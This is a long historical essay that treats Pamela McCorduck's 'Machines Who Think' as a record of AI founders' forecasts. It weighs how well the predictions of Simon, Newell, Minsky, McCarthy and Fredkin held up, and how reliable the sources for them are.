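# Pamela McCorduck's Machines Who Think as a record of the AI founders' forecasts

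## How was Machines Who Think made, and what kind of source is it?

*Machines Who Think* (1979) is a history of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. The American writer Pamela McCorduck based it on taped interviews with the scientists who had started the field about twenty years earlier. It centres on four of them: Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and John McCarthy of Stanford University. All four attended the 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. They were in mid-career when McCorduck interviewed them, and they talked about what they expected machines to do as well as what machines had done, so the book is also a record of their forecasts.

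In this report, a forecast is a statement that a machine will be able to do some named thing, with or without a date. Its horizon is the number of years between when it was made and the date it names. Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work; the founders used several looser phrases for it. For example, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil told a television interviewer in 2012 that AI would reach human levels by around 2029, a horizon of seventeen years. McCorduck (2019) quotes him in her memoir, *This Could Be Important*.

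### A novelist among computer scientists

McCorduck (1940–2021) came to California from England at the age of seven and studied English at Berkeley. From about 1960 she got to know two young teachers in the business school there, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, both former doctoral students of Simon's. She helped them with *Computers and Thought* (1963), a collection of papers that became the first AI textbook. By 1965 she was Feigenbaum's assistant at Stanford, and everyone who wanted to see him had to come through her office. McCarthy was setting up his AI laboratory in the hills a few miles away.

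McCorduck left for New York, took up writing at Columbia University, and in 1969 married the computer scientist Joseph Traub. In 1971 Traub became head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, and McCorduck, who had written two novels, taught English at the University of Pittsburgh. Simon walked past their house on his way home from work. She would offer him a sherry, and he stopped almost every week. From 1976 Newell, Simon and their wives also belonged to a small discussion group that she organised. The founders of AI in Pittsburgh were thus her friends and her husband's colleagues both before and while she wrote about them.

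### The interviews of 1974 and 1975

McCorduck dates the idea for the book to 4 July 1973, during a summer at Stanford. She had thought of writing a novel about the AI researchers but decided that a history would be easier, because she expected only to interview a few people and splice the tapes together. Over lunch, McCarthy tried to talk her out of it, saying it was too soon because the major ideas had not yet emerged. He then told her stories for nearly four hours and agreed to cooperate. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also agreed to cooperate, partly, she suspected, to keep her occupied so that she would not pull Traub away from Pittsburgh.

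Money was harder to find. The Office of Naval Research promised to think about it. The National Science Foundation objected that McCorduck was a writer, not a historian of science, and the National Endowment for the Humanities turned her down. An anonymous donor at MIT then paid for her travel and transcription. She learned only after publication that he was Edward Fredkin, an MIT computer scientist with a private foundation and one of the people she had interviewed. According to SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016), an entry in an online directory of archives, however, the National Endowment for the Humanities funded the project. McCorduck's version is probably right, because it is more detailed and she gave it consistently in her memoir and in an interview the same year. Fredkin's funding can hardly have led her to treat him more gently, since she did not know it was his.

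McCorduck conducted the interviews in 1974 and 1975. SNAC lists thirty-six interviewees. Besides the four founders, they include Claude Shannon, who created information theory; J. C. Shaw, the programmer who worked with Newell and Simon on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic; several British researchers, including Donald Michie and I. J. Good; and two of the field's harshest critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. McCorduck interviewed Feigenbaum first. She spoke to Minsky on 12 October 1974 and to Shaw on 16 June 1975.

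McCorduck gave the interview transcripts and her research papers to Carnegie Mellon's archives in 1978, according to the university's obituary, *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity* (Aupperlee, 2021). The collection also holds audio cassettes, including interviews with Simon and Newell. Readers can therefore check the book's quotations against the transcripts and, in some cases, the recordings.

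### What the interviews are evidence of

Historians distinguish contemporaneous sources, such as a paper or talk from the time of a forecast, from retrospective ones, such as an interview given years later. McCorduck's tapes are both, depending on what a historian uses them for. Minsky's predictions to her in October 1974 about what machines would one day do are contemporaneous evidence of what he expected then. But when he described the hopes of 1956 that same afternoon, he was recalling them eighteen years later, and events since then may have helped or misled his memory.

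In the book's best-known anecdote, Feigenbaum told McCorduck that Simon had walked into a classroom in January 1956 and announced, "Over Christmas, Allen Newell and I invented a thinking machine." Feigenbaum was a student in the room, and historians have no better witness. But when McCorduck repeated the line to Simon, he laughed in disbelief and asked, "Did I say that?" He did not deny it, and the story may well be true. Still, the wording comes from Feigenbaum's memory, so a careful writer would not cite it as Simon's exact words.

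McCorduck's recollections of her own project contain the same kind of error. In the foreword to the 2004 edition, she dated McCarthy's emergency landing in Alaska, which had given her the idea for a book, to the early summer of 1974. In her memoir, for which she could draw on her journal, she placed both the landing and the idea in 1973. A one-year error is harmless here, but in a forecast it would change the horizon, and a founder looking back has more reason than she had to remember selectively. For the 1950s, papers from that decade therefore have to come before later recollections. Simon, at least, had kept his papers, and McCorduck found his files crammed with notes from 1956.

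### The two editions

*Machines Who Think* has fourteen chapters in five parts, and McCorduck's table of contents briefly summarizes each. Part I, "Beginnings", runs from ancient legends of artificial servants to the first computers and the early comparisons of brains with machines. Part II, "The Turning Point", covers the Dartmouth conference, the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon, and game-playing programs. Part III, "Resistance", deals with the critics. Part IV, "Realizations", moves through robots, language and vision to programs in practical use. Part V, "The Tensions of Choice", discusses the moral questions and the future.

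The founders' forecasts are scattered through the book. Chapter 7, "Fun and Games", is about chess and checkers, and chess was the subject of one of Simon and Newell's 1957 forecasts. Chapter 9, "L'Affaire Dreyfus", is the richest source. McCorduck promises "prophecies, insults, and other scientific high jinks" in her summary, and she presents the Dreyfus quarrel as a case study in how committed people on both sides find what they expect to find. Chapter 10 covers Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI in California, and the "scurrilous publicity" around it, which included a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The last two chapters are the most openly speculative. Chapter 13 opens with the questions of whether artificial intelligence can be created and whether it should be, and Chapter 14, "Forging the Gods", ends with guesses about where the field might go.

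A K Peters published the 25th anniversary edition of *Machines Who Think* in 2004, and the book grew from 375 pages to 565. In an email a few months before he died, Simon had urged McCorduck to republish it. She kept the five parts and added new material around them. On her web page for the edition, McCorduck (2004) describes a new foreword, a 30,000-word afterword on the field since 1979, and two timelines, one for AI in the narrow sense and one for the longer history of how people have gathered and organised information. Citations to this edition can mislead because the date 2004 covers both the original chapters, which rest on interviews from 1974 and 1975, and the afterword, which McCorduck wrote with another quarter of a century's hindsight.

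### Mirowski's criticism

Philip Mirowski, an economics professor at the University of Notre Dame, went back to McCorduck's transcripts and came away dissatisfied with the book. *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years* (2003), his review for *AI Magazine*, begins with praise, saying that no rival history had been more successful and that most later ones had adopted both her chronology and her larger story. But he objected to the larger story, in which AI fulfils an old dream of Western culture and, as McCorduck wrote, "did not originate in the search for solutions to practical problems". Mirowski calls such a history internalist, meaning that it explains everything through the thinking of insiders.

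He attributed the slant to Simon. He wrote that McCorduck had conceded her account was personal but had not revealed how much her friendships at Carnegie Mellon had influenced it. He saw Simon's opinions in the central place she gave to symbol processing, the approach that treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. He considered that approach somewhat outdated by the later 1970s. He also saw Simon's opinions in her disdain for philosophers, her view that the mathematician John von Neumann had been perversely wrong about computer intelligence, and her choice of Dartmouth as the pivotal event.

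Yet according to Mirowski, McCorduck ignored Simon's view, which he stated repeatedly, that AI had developed alongside operations research, the use of mathematics to plan military and business operations, and that the two had separated only after about 1960. Shaw told her much the same, saying he had seen AI as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research" and not as the threat familiar from science fiction. She did not pursue the remark. Her text mentions operations research only twice, once in connection with the Victorian inventor Charles Babbage and once in noting that Simon and Newell had first delivered their forecasts to the Operations Research Society of America.

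Mirowski thought this omission left much unexplained, including why AI found early university homes in business schools and why it relied largely on military money between 1962 and 1975. Newell, Shaw and Simon developed the Logic Theorist at the RAND Corporation, a centre of operations research in California, and Mirowski preferred to place AI's birth at a 1950 RAND meeting rather than at Dartmouth. He found the mathematics of game theory and decision theory throughout the early programs. He thought operations research also helped explain Britain's slow start in AI, since British operations researchers had stuck to simple methods and had little use for computers.

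Mirowski's remarks about the founders' aims matter most for understanding their forecasts. He argued that Newell and Simon stayed deliberately vague about whether they wanted machines to replace human thinkers or to assist them, because the vagueness helped a new discipline get started. McCorduck kept the first aim and dropped the second. The transcripts give him some support. Minsky told McCorduck that Newell and Simon had "always pretended" to be interested in how humans work, while his own group had pretended not to care. If Mirowski is right, some of the founders' statements about what machines would soon do were also sales talk, aimed at managers and generals who might pay for the work, and McCorduck's account makes them look more like simple statements of belief.

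Some of this criticism goes beyond the evidence. Shaw was contrasting AI with a science-fiction menace, whereas McCorduck's theme was an ancient wish, so it is hard to read his words as an explicit rejection of her whole framing. Mirowski also had his own history to promote, and cites his book *Machine Dreams* (2002) in support of it. However, McCorduck herself later provided evidence for the criticism of her friendship with Simon. Her memoir describes the weekly sherries, the flirtatious laughter on the interview tapes, and a journal entry from February 1974 in which her husband teases her about her "sweet tooth for Herb".

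Her defence is in the subtitle, *A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*. It fairly justifies her choice of what to write about, but is less helpful to readers who treat the book as a complete list of what the founders expected. She never claimed it was complete, and she reports that she came across a forecast Simon had made in 1965 only later. Her affection did not permanently keep her from criticism, since in the memoir she finds Simon's explanation of his earlier forecasts "not entirely" convincing. The archive is a stronger safeguard. Mirowski could quote what Shaw and Minsky had told her because she had kept the transcripts and given them away, and anyone who suspects that she trimmed a forecast can check the same way.

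### What McCorduck herself expected

McCorduck did not share the founders' certainty when she began. In her memoir she calls her younger self agnostic, unable to judge the scientific importance of the work but confident that AI would arrive at some unknown date. Her journal is better evidence than this later recollection. On 3 November 1974, while the interviews were under way, she wrote that she would now welcome a new form of intelligence living alongside people. Simon had asked her whether machines should be allowed to replace people if they preserved human values better, and he was astonished that she did not dismiss the idea at once.

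Five years later she was still hedging. "The final chapter is very wishy-washy, frankly," she said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Pamela McCorduck* (2019), adding that when she finished the book she had not known whether the field would succeed. Her 1979 summary of that chapter is bolder than the remark suggests, at least about what was at stake. In it she reports the claim that AI would be to the understanding of mind what the theory of evolution was to biology, though she was unsure whether or when this would happen.

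Around 2004 McCorduck described herself as an optimist on the whole, but "not nearly as certain" as Kurzweil about the time scale. She wrote that significant AI would come, "but not in a rush", and pointed to a desert race for driverless vehicles that March, in which the best entry had stopped after little more than seven miles. By 2019 she would give no dates. She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Geoffrey Hinton's learning algorithm dated from 1986 but became useful only decades later, when computers were good enough, and asked who could have forecast that. She had also watched her friend Simon make forecasts, and said he was a sensible man who had been "terrible about making these predictions".

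## What did Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predict, and what happened?

Simon owes most of his reputation as a bad forecaster to one talk. He gave it to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957, and the journal *Operations Research* published it early in 1958 with Newell as co-author. It contained four predictions, each for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
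2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Simon also made a larger claim, close to a forecast of human-level AI, but gave no date for it. He said the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had tackled.

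The blog Conversable Economist reprinted much of Simon's reasoning in 2020. He distinguished well-structured problems, which come with numbers and a known method of solution, from ill-structured ones, which have vague goals or no known method. He thought executives faced mostly ill-structured problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. People solve these with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer. Simon believed he and his colleagues now had the elements of a theory of heuristics and could program computers to use them.

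Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". They included a program that distinguished the letter O from the letter A, the Logic Theorist, a program that played checkers fairly well, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music. He extrapolated the ten-year horizon from how fast this small body of work was growing.

### Dreyfus's attack and the book's account of it

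McCorduck interviewed Simon for the book in 1974, seven years after the ten-year deadline had passed, and his explanation for the predictions never quite convinced her. In *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of her 2019 memoir, she asks what drove him to "such farfetched stuff" and turns to his character. She writes that he was fiercely competitive and believed a win counted only if he came from behind.

McCorduck's summary of the book's ninth chapter promises "prophecies". These almost certainly include the four predictions above, because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had built his case against AI on them. His RAND Corporation paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), quoted all four in its introduction. Dreyfus hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality".

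Dreyfus thought the field kept repeating one pattern, an early success followed by unexpected difficulty, and chess was his main example. In 1955 Newell had written that nobody could predict whether the mechanisms he suggested for a chess program would work. Two years later he and Simon made the championship prediction. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their program as good in the opening, though they had not finished debugging it. In October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Meanwhile the mathematician Norbert Wiener was telling philosophers that machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. Dreyfus accused the three programmers of keeping silent while this myth grew.

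His explanation was that people are dimly aware of many cues they never examine one by one, can tell the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones, and can tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it. He held that digital programs could do none of this, and that progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity would need computers "of an entirely different sort".

The founders' circle was furious with Dreyfus. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden the difficulties. McCorduck enjoyed what happened next. In her chapter summary, she writes that a computer "walloped him at chess" and adds that Dreyfus's demands "continue to be met. (Or do they?)". The defeat is a weak argument against Dreyfus, because he had written that no chess program in 1965 could play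 even at amateur level, and a better program written later could not make that false. His guesses about permanent limits were easier to criticize. *AI prediction case study 2*, an online assessment of his paper, praises most of his predictions as prescient but faults him for extremes such as his suggestion that "the boundary may be near".

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) encountered this dispute while studying old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder. *Machines Who Think* left him with the impression that Dreyfus had argued badly, had misunderstood the state of AI and deserved to be ignored. He had already expected little from a critic who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. Then he read Dreyfus's 1965 paper and found its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and that those who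 did often misstated its claims.

Muehlhauser had fifty years of hindsight, as he acknowledges. He also cites McCorduck's eighth chapter, on AI's critics in general, although her main account of Dreyfus is in the ninth. Even so, he is a careful reader, and the opinion he formed from the book changed when he read the original document. The book is more reliable on how Dreyfus struck the people he attacked than on whether he was right.

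McCorduck granted that Dreyfus had something to teach. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes her complaint that through his derisiveness "he has estranged anyone he might have enlightened". Newell (1983), one of her main subjects, thought *Machines Who Think* went further than almost anything else then written about AI's past, but he did not consider it a detached history and saw in it no "deliberate historiographic pretensions".

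### Simon's own verdict

In June 1994, Simon told Stewart (1994), in *Omni Interview*, that every prediction except the one about chess "actually took place in the following ten years", allowing for a quibble over the word "most" in the psychology prediction. He said he had been "off by a factor of four" on chess.

Four years later William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, wrote to ask Simon where the chess prediction had appeared in print. Simon replied within about an hour. *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) contains the exchange. Simon gave the reference, advised Rapaport to read the whole article, and called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons, and added in parentheses, "Some people never seem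 to learn."

The original wording supports him less well than this suggests.

### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. This took forty years rather than the ten first predicted, which matched the second forecast Simon had given Stewart in 1994.

Simon's "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came. That is hard to reconcile with a 1958 passage, quoted by Dreyfus, in which Simon, Newell and Shaw wrote that the problem-solving power they still lacked required "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Dreyfus thought people had already put a great deal of time and energy into computer chess by 1965, with few results.

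Deep Blue's method was also awkward for Simon. He had based the prediction on heuristics, and he told Stewart that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities, while the best chess computer of 1994 examined 50 million positions before a move. Deep Blue relied on the same kind of brute force, so the forecast came true without vindicating the theory behind it. Gobet writes in an obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, that Simon was pleased that a computer had won but disappointed that heuristic search had not done it.

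Some people also doubted that Deep Blue was the champion. Crocker (1997), writing on a mailing list a few months after the match, pointed out that its makers had built it specifically to beat Kasparov. He thought it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. Simon's proviso about the rules partly answers this objection, since the official championship is a contest between people.

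Strong players were sceptical from the start. In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, the chess master Hans Berliner says he laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess". He dates the talk to 1956, a year too early. Berliner later built a strong chess program, HITECH, which Gobet calls perhaps the best example of Simon's ideas applied in top-level computer chess.

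John McCarthy made a more modest chess forecast than Simon's, about a national champion instead of the world champion, and bet on it. In August 1968, nine months after Simon's deadline had passed, he lost a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh to David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn 1982) reports that McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong, and Donald Michie, their host, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the day. He did not lose a match to a computer until 1989, about twenty-one years after the forecast, so McCarthy was off by a factor of two even with ten more years of evidence than Simon had.

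### An important new theorem

Simon recalled an easier version of this prediction for Stewart, saying that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem". The 1957 version required the computer to discover and prove a new theorem. Simon named no theorem that qualified.

The early proofs do not meet the original standard, because they were of results already established decades before. The Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. The New York Times (2001) quotes Russell's reply to Simon, which said he wished he and Whitehead had known a machine could do this before they "wasted 10 years doing it by hand". The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without using heuristics, which, as Dreyfus pointed out, did little to support Simon's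 theory.

Herbert Gelernter's geometry program looked more promising. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby announced that it had found a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. The proof needs no extra lines, because the triangle and its mirror image have matching sides, so their angles must match too. Gelernter himself forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and in 1965 Dreyfus reported that they were not.

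The prediction had not come true by its deadline, but computers later proved results that people had failed to prove. In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s. Whether that counts as a late fulfillment of the prediction depends on what "discover" means, because mathematicians had already stated the conjecture and lacked only a proof.

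The results of 2026 leave much less room for argument. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Although people posed the question, a machine determined the answer, so on a strict reading of "discover",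 Simon's prediction took nearly seventy years to come true instead of ten.

### Music

Simon defended this prediction with a test of his own. Lejaren Hiller and his collaborators at the University of Illinois had used a computer to compose the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*. Simon told Stewart that he had played recordings of both to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and that the musicians found them aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music", he added.

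In his 1957 talk, Simon predicted that critics would accept the music as having considerable aesthetic value. A few musicians telling a colleague that they find a piece interesting falls well short of that. In the same talk, Simon reported that a "competent judge" already found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting. By that standard, the prediction had come true before he made it. He offered no evidence that the music met the stricter standard by 1967, and he never said which critics would count or how many, so nobody can put a firm date on the prediction's success.

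### Psychology

This prediction and the claim about machines that think annoyed people at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to apply words like "think" and "create" to machines without defining them. Simon and Newell answered that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans". Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount the exchange in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* and trace how slowly psychologists changed their minds.

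As late as 1969, Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had run no simulations of thinking, although it owned a computer and one of its founders, George Miller, favoured the new approach. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went on debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even at Carnegie Mellon, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "did not become believers". Gigerenzer and Goldstein date wide acceptance of the approach to the late 1970s, when personal computers reached psychology laboratories.

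By 1967, then, most psychological theories were plainly not programs, though the prediction had said "most" would be. Whether it came true later depends on its second half, which also allowed qualitative statements about programs. Many psychologists came to describe the mind as processing information, and a generous judge could count their theories as such statements, though a stricter one would require actual programs. This success did not last in the form Simon wanted. Gobet reports that Simon was disappointed in his last years as connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units, and then neuroscience overtook his kind of psychology.

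### "Any work that a man can do"

The "visible future" claim set no deadline. Muehlhauser finds its meaning unclear but thinks that, alongside the ten-year predictions, it suggests Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades. If Simon did expect that, he was wrong. Conversable Economist still judged the goal "a considerable distance" away in 2020, though that was before the mathematics of 2026.

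In 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years, or by 1980, machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual version, in which he promised this for 1985. That date counts the twenty years from 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay in a book.

The sentence comes from a passage about jobs, which Muehlhauser quotes at length. Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which, even if machines can do every task, it is more efficient to give them the tasks where their lead over people is greatest and leave the rest to people. He expected people to keep work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been forecasting human-level AI.

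In the passage, Simon said that machines would "technologically" be able to do all human work by 1980 or 1985, which was wrong by either date. He did not say that they would take every job, contrary to the popular reading. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have work even if machines could do all of it. McCorduck blurs this distinction in *Herbert Simon*, where she has him asserting that a machine would actually do any human job within twenty years. Her verdict is "not in twenty years; not in fifty".

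Newell rejected the idea of a lasting division of labour between people and machines. In the mid-1970s he told McCorduck that machines would keep getting smarter until there was not much left for people to do, but he did not say when this would happen.

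## What did Minsky, McCarthy and Fredkin expect, and which quotations can be trusted?

Simon and Newell mostly forecast particular feats, such as a chess championship, that others could later check. Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Edward Fredkin talked more about general intelligence, and some of their best-known forecasts survive only in second-hand accounts. The most famous comes from a magazine article that Minsky disowned.

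### Minsky in his own words

In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said he was "very optimistic" about machines that solve intellectual problems. He said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. By 1967 he was more certain. He wrote in a book that year that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser quotes both passages. They are Minsky's own words from the time, so they do not depend on McCorduck's tapes or anyone's memory.

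The 1961 statement is hard to score. No machine had surpassed people in general intelligence when Minsky died in 2016, fifty-five years later. But he committed himself to very little by saying "may", and the youngest people who heard or read him could still be alive.

Minsky's 1967 statement is firmer. If a generation is twenty-five to thirty years, its deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Kurzweil (2001) reviewed the field's progress in *Turing's Prophecy*, the text of a talk he first gave in 1995. Though no pessimist, he observed that proving theorems and playing respectable chess had turned out to be the easy part, while the skills of a five-year-old, such as telling a dog from a cat or tying a shoelace, had proved elusive. Those skills are large compartments of intellect, so Minsky's forecast failed.

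Minsky was confident partly because he thought machine intelligence needed little computing power. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas". He was ready to bet that the same machine, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a human, and that eventually it might do the same with handwriting. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The 704 dated from the mid-1950s, and Muehlhauser cites a comparison in which a Samsung smartphone is 2.9 million times faster. If a 704 was nearly enough, the field mainly lacked programs, and clever people might write those quickly.

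### The *Life* quotation

The general-interest magazine *Life* published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about SRI's mobile robot Shakey, in its 20 November 1970 issue. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would be able to grease a car, read Shakespeare and tell a joke. Then it would start educating itself, reach genius level within months, and soon afterwards have "incalculable" powers.

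The forecast was that this machine would arrive between 1973 and 1978. Darrach added that he had checked the forecast with other researchers. Many thought it "somewhat wishful", and a common reply was to ask for fifteen years, until 1985.

McCorduck gives strong reasons not to give this contemporaneous source its usual priority over what its subjects said later. In her tenth chapter, which Muehlhauser quotes, she wrote that the AI community felt itself the victim of "outright lies", and that Minsky "wrote a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". These passages count against the three-to-eight-year forecast, so *Machines Who Think* is a poor authority to cite for it.

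McCorduck's witness was Bertram Raphael, one of the three men Darrach named as heads of the Shakey project. Darrach's article opens with a scene he says he watched. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks in at every open door, and finds a platform with a block on it in the fourth room. It pushes a ramp up to the platform, drives up and nudges the block off. Darrach says he got gooseflesh watching it.

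Raphael told McCorduck that nothing of the kind had happened. He said his group was switching computer systems the whole time Darrach was there and never demonstrated anything for him. He also said the article contained many direct quotations that were "imaginary or completely out of context". If Raphael was right about the corridor, Darrach invented an event, which makes it more plausible that he invented quotations too.

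Darrach also made plain errors. He misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right devices and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, laying planks over crevices. The historian Daniel Crevier replied that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". The moon claim is more serious than the careless mistake over Turing's name because it shows how much Darrach would exaggerate what engineers had built.

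Another passage in the article suggests that Minsky would have been rash to promise a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1973. Darrach reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort that same autumn to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary, who had a little lamb, did not have it for lunch.

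Crevier wrote in 1993 that Minsky had "vehemently denied" the statement on seeing it in print and had issued a letter denouncing the article. Minsky denied it again in an interview published in 1997, saying the quotation was "made up". He recalled that his own view, which he called realism and credited to McCarthy, was that with really hard work, an intelligent system would arrive in four to four hundred years.

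All of these witnesses had a stake in the dispute. Minsky had a reputation to protect, Raphael's robot could not do what *Life* had claimed, and McCorduck was reporting the grievances of people she liked. Raphael worked in California, so he could not know what Minsky had said to Darrach in a separate conversation. "Out of context" is a milder charge than "imaginary", because Minsky could still have said something similar with conditions attached. The rebuttal might settle this, but Muehlhauser found no copy and asked whether anyone still had one.

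Minsky's memory of having been realistic is doubtful too. Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing the four-to-four-hundred-year range before 1981, and the range does not fit his published 1967 prediction that the problem of AI would be largely solved within a generation.

On balance, Minsky's denial is still more believable than the quotation. McCorduck and Crevier both report that he objected at the time, before the forecast had failed, so he was not simply disowning a wrong prediction. Three to eight years was also an extreme forecast, even for the optimists.

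I. J. Good, a British mathematician and another of McCorduck's interviewees, had published some of the boldest forecasts of the period. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take about twenty years, and in 1962 he guessed that the resulting explosion of machine-made science would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for the "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years and 42 per cent expected it to take more than fifty.

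The 1967 book is therefore the better source for what Minsky expected around 1970. The *Life* quotation is good evidence of what a large magazine published, and a writer who quotes it should add that Minsky denied it.

### McCarthy's decade and his five centuries

McCarthy's shortest forecast comes secondhand from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started his Stanford laboratory in 1963, McCarthy meant to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, a goal Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec was still a schoolboy in 1963, so he was passing on what he had heard or worked out later. A goal is also not quite a forecast, since people starting a laboratory may aim at something they think merely possible.

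McCarthy's own estimate was very different. In a 1977 article, he said that further work needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and believed it would take "five to 500 years". A year later, another article attributed to him the same range for domestic robots. Muehlhauser looked for an earlier use of the line and found none.

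This is nearly useless as a forecast, because almost any outcome would fit a range of 1982 to 2477. It is more useful as a diagnosis of the field. McCarthy thought AI was short of ideas, which nobody can schedule, and that a big engineering effort would help less and should come later.

Moravec's claim and McCarthy's figure can both be right if McCarthy changed his mind. He seems to have started as an optimist. At the 1961 panel he told Pierce that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static and based on the computers of the day. According to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, McCarthy said at a 2006 conference that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser guesses from such evidence that McCarthy's early expectations resembled Simon's and Minsky's. That seems reasonable, but none of the evidence confirms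 the ten years.

The change had probably come by July 1973, as Moravec's decade was running out. McCarthy told McCorduck over lunch that month that the major ideas had not yet emerged. She reports the remark in her memoir, and it fits what he said in print four years later. But McCorduck still noted his "wonderful intelligent optimism" in her journal, along with his habit of answering any complaint about technology by insisting that a technological solution existed.

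### Fredkin's machines

Fredkin, McCorduck's secret funder, gave her some of the strangest passages in *Machines Who Think*. He suspected that machines and people would not communicate much, and asked her to imagine two artificial intelligences, Sam and George, standing side by side so that they could exchange information over a very wide channel. If a person knocked on Sam and asked what they were talking about, Sam would reply "Things in general", because he would have no way of explaining. In the time it took to knock and ask, Sam would probably have told George more than the whole human race had said in its history.

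These words are in the book and come from its interviews, so they are good evidence of what Fredkin thought in the mid-1970s. He was describing what very intelligent machines would be like once built, and he didn't say in what year machines like Sam and George would exist.

Other remarks linked to Fredkin have weaker sources. In her memoir McCorduck writes that more than forty years earlier he had expected mature AIs to find humans dull, and that "maybe they'd keep us as pets". The date fits her interviews, but this is her paraphrase from 2019. Darrach had already quoted Minsky in *Life* making nearly the same joke, that with luck the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Either the idea was circulating at MIT or one man's remark was later credited to the other. Darrach's quotations are disputed, so his article cannot settle who said it first.

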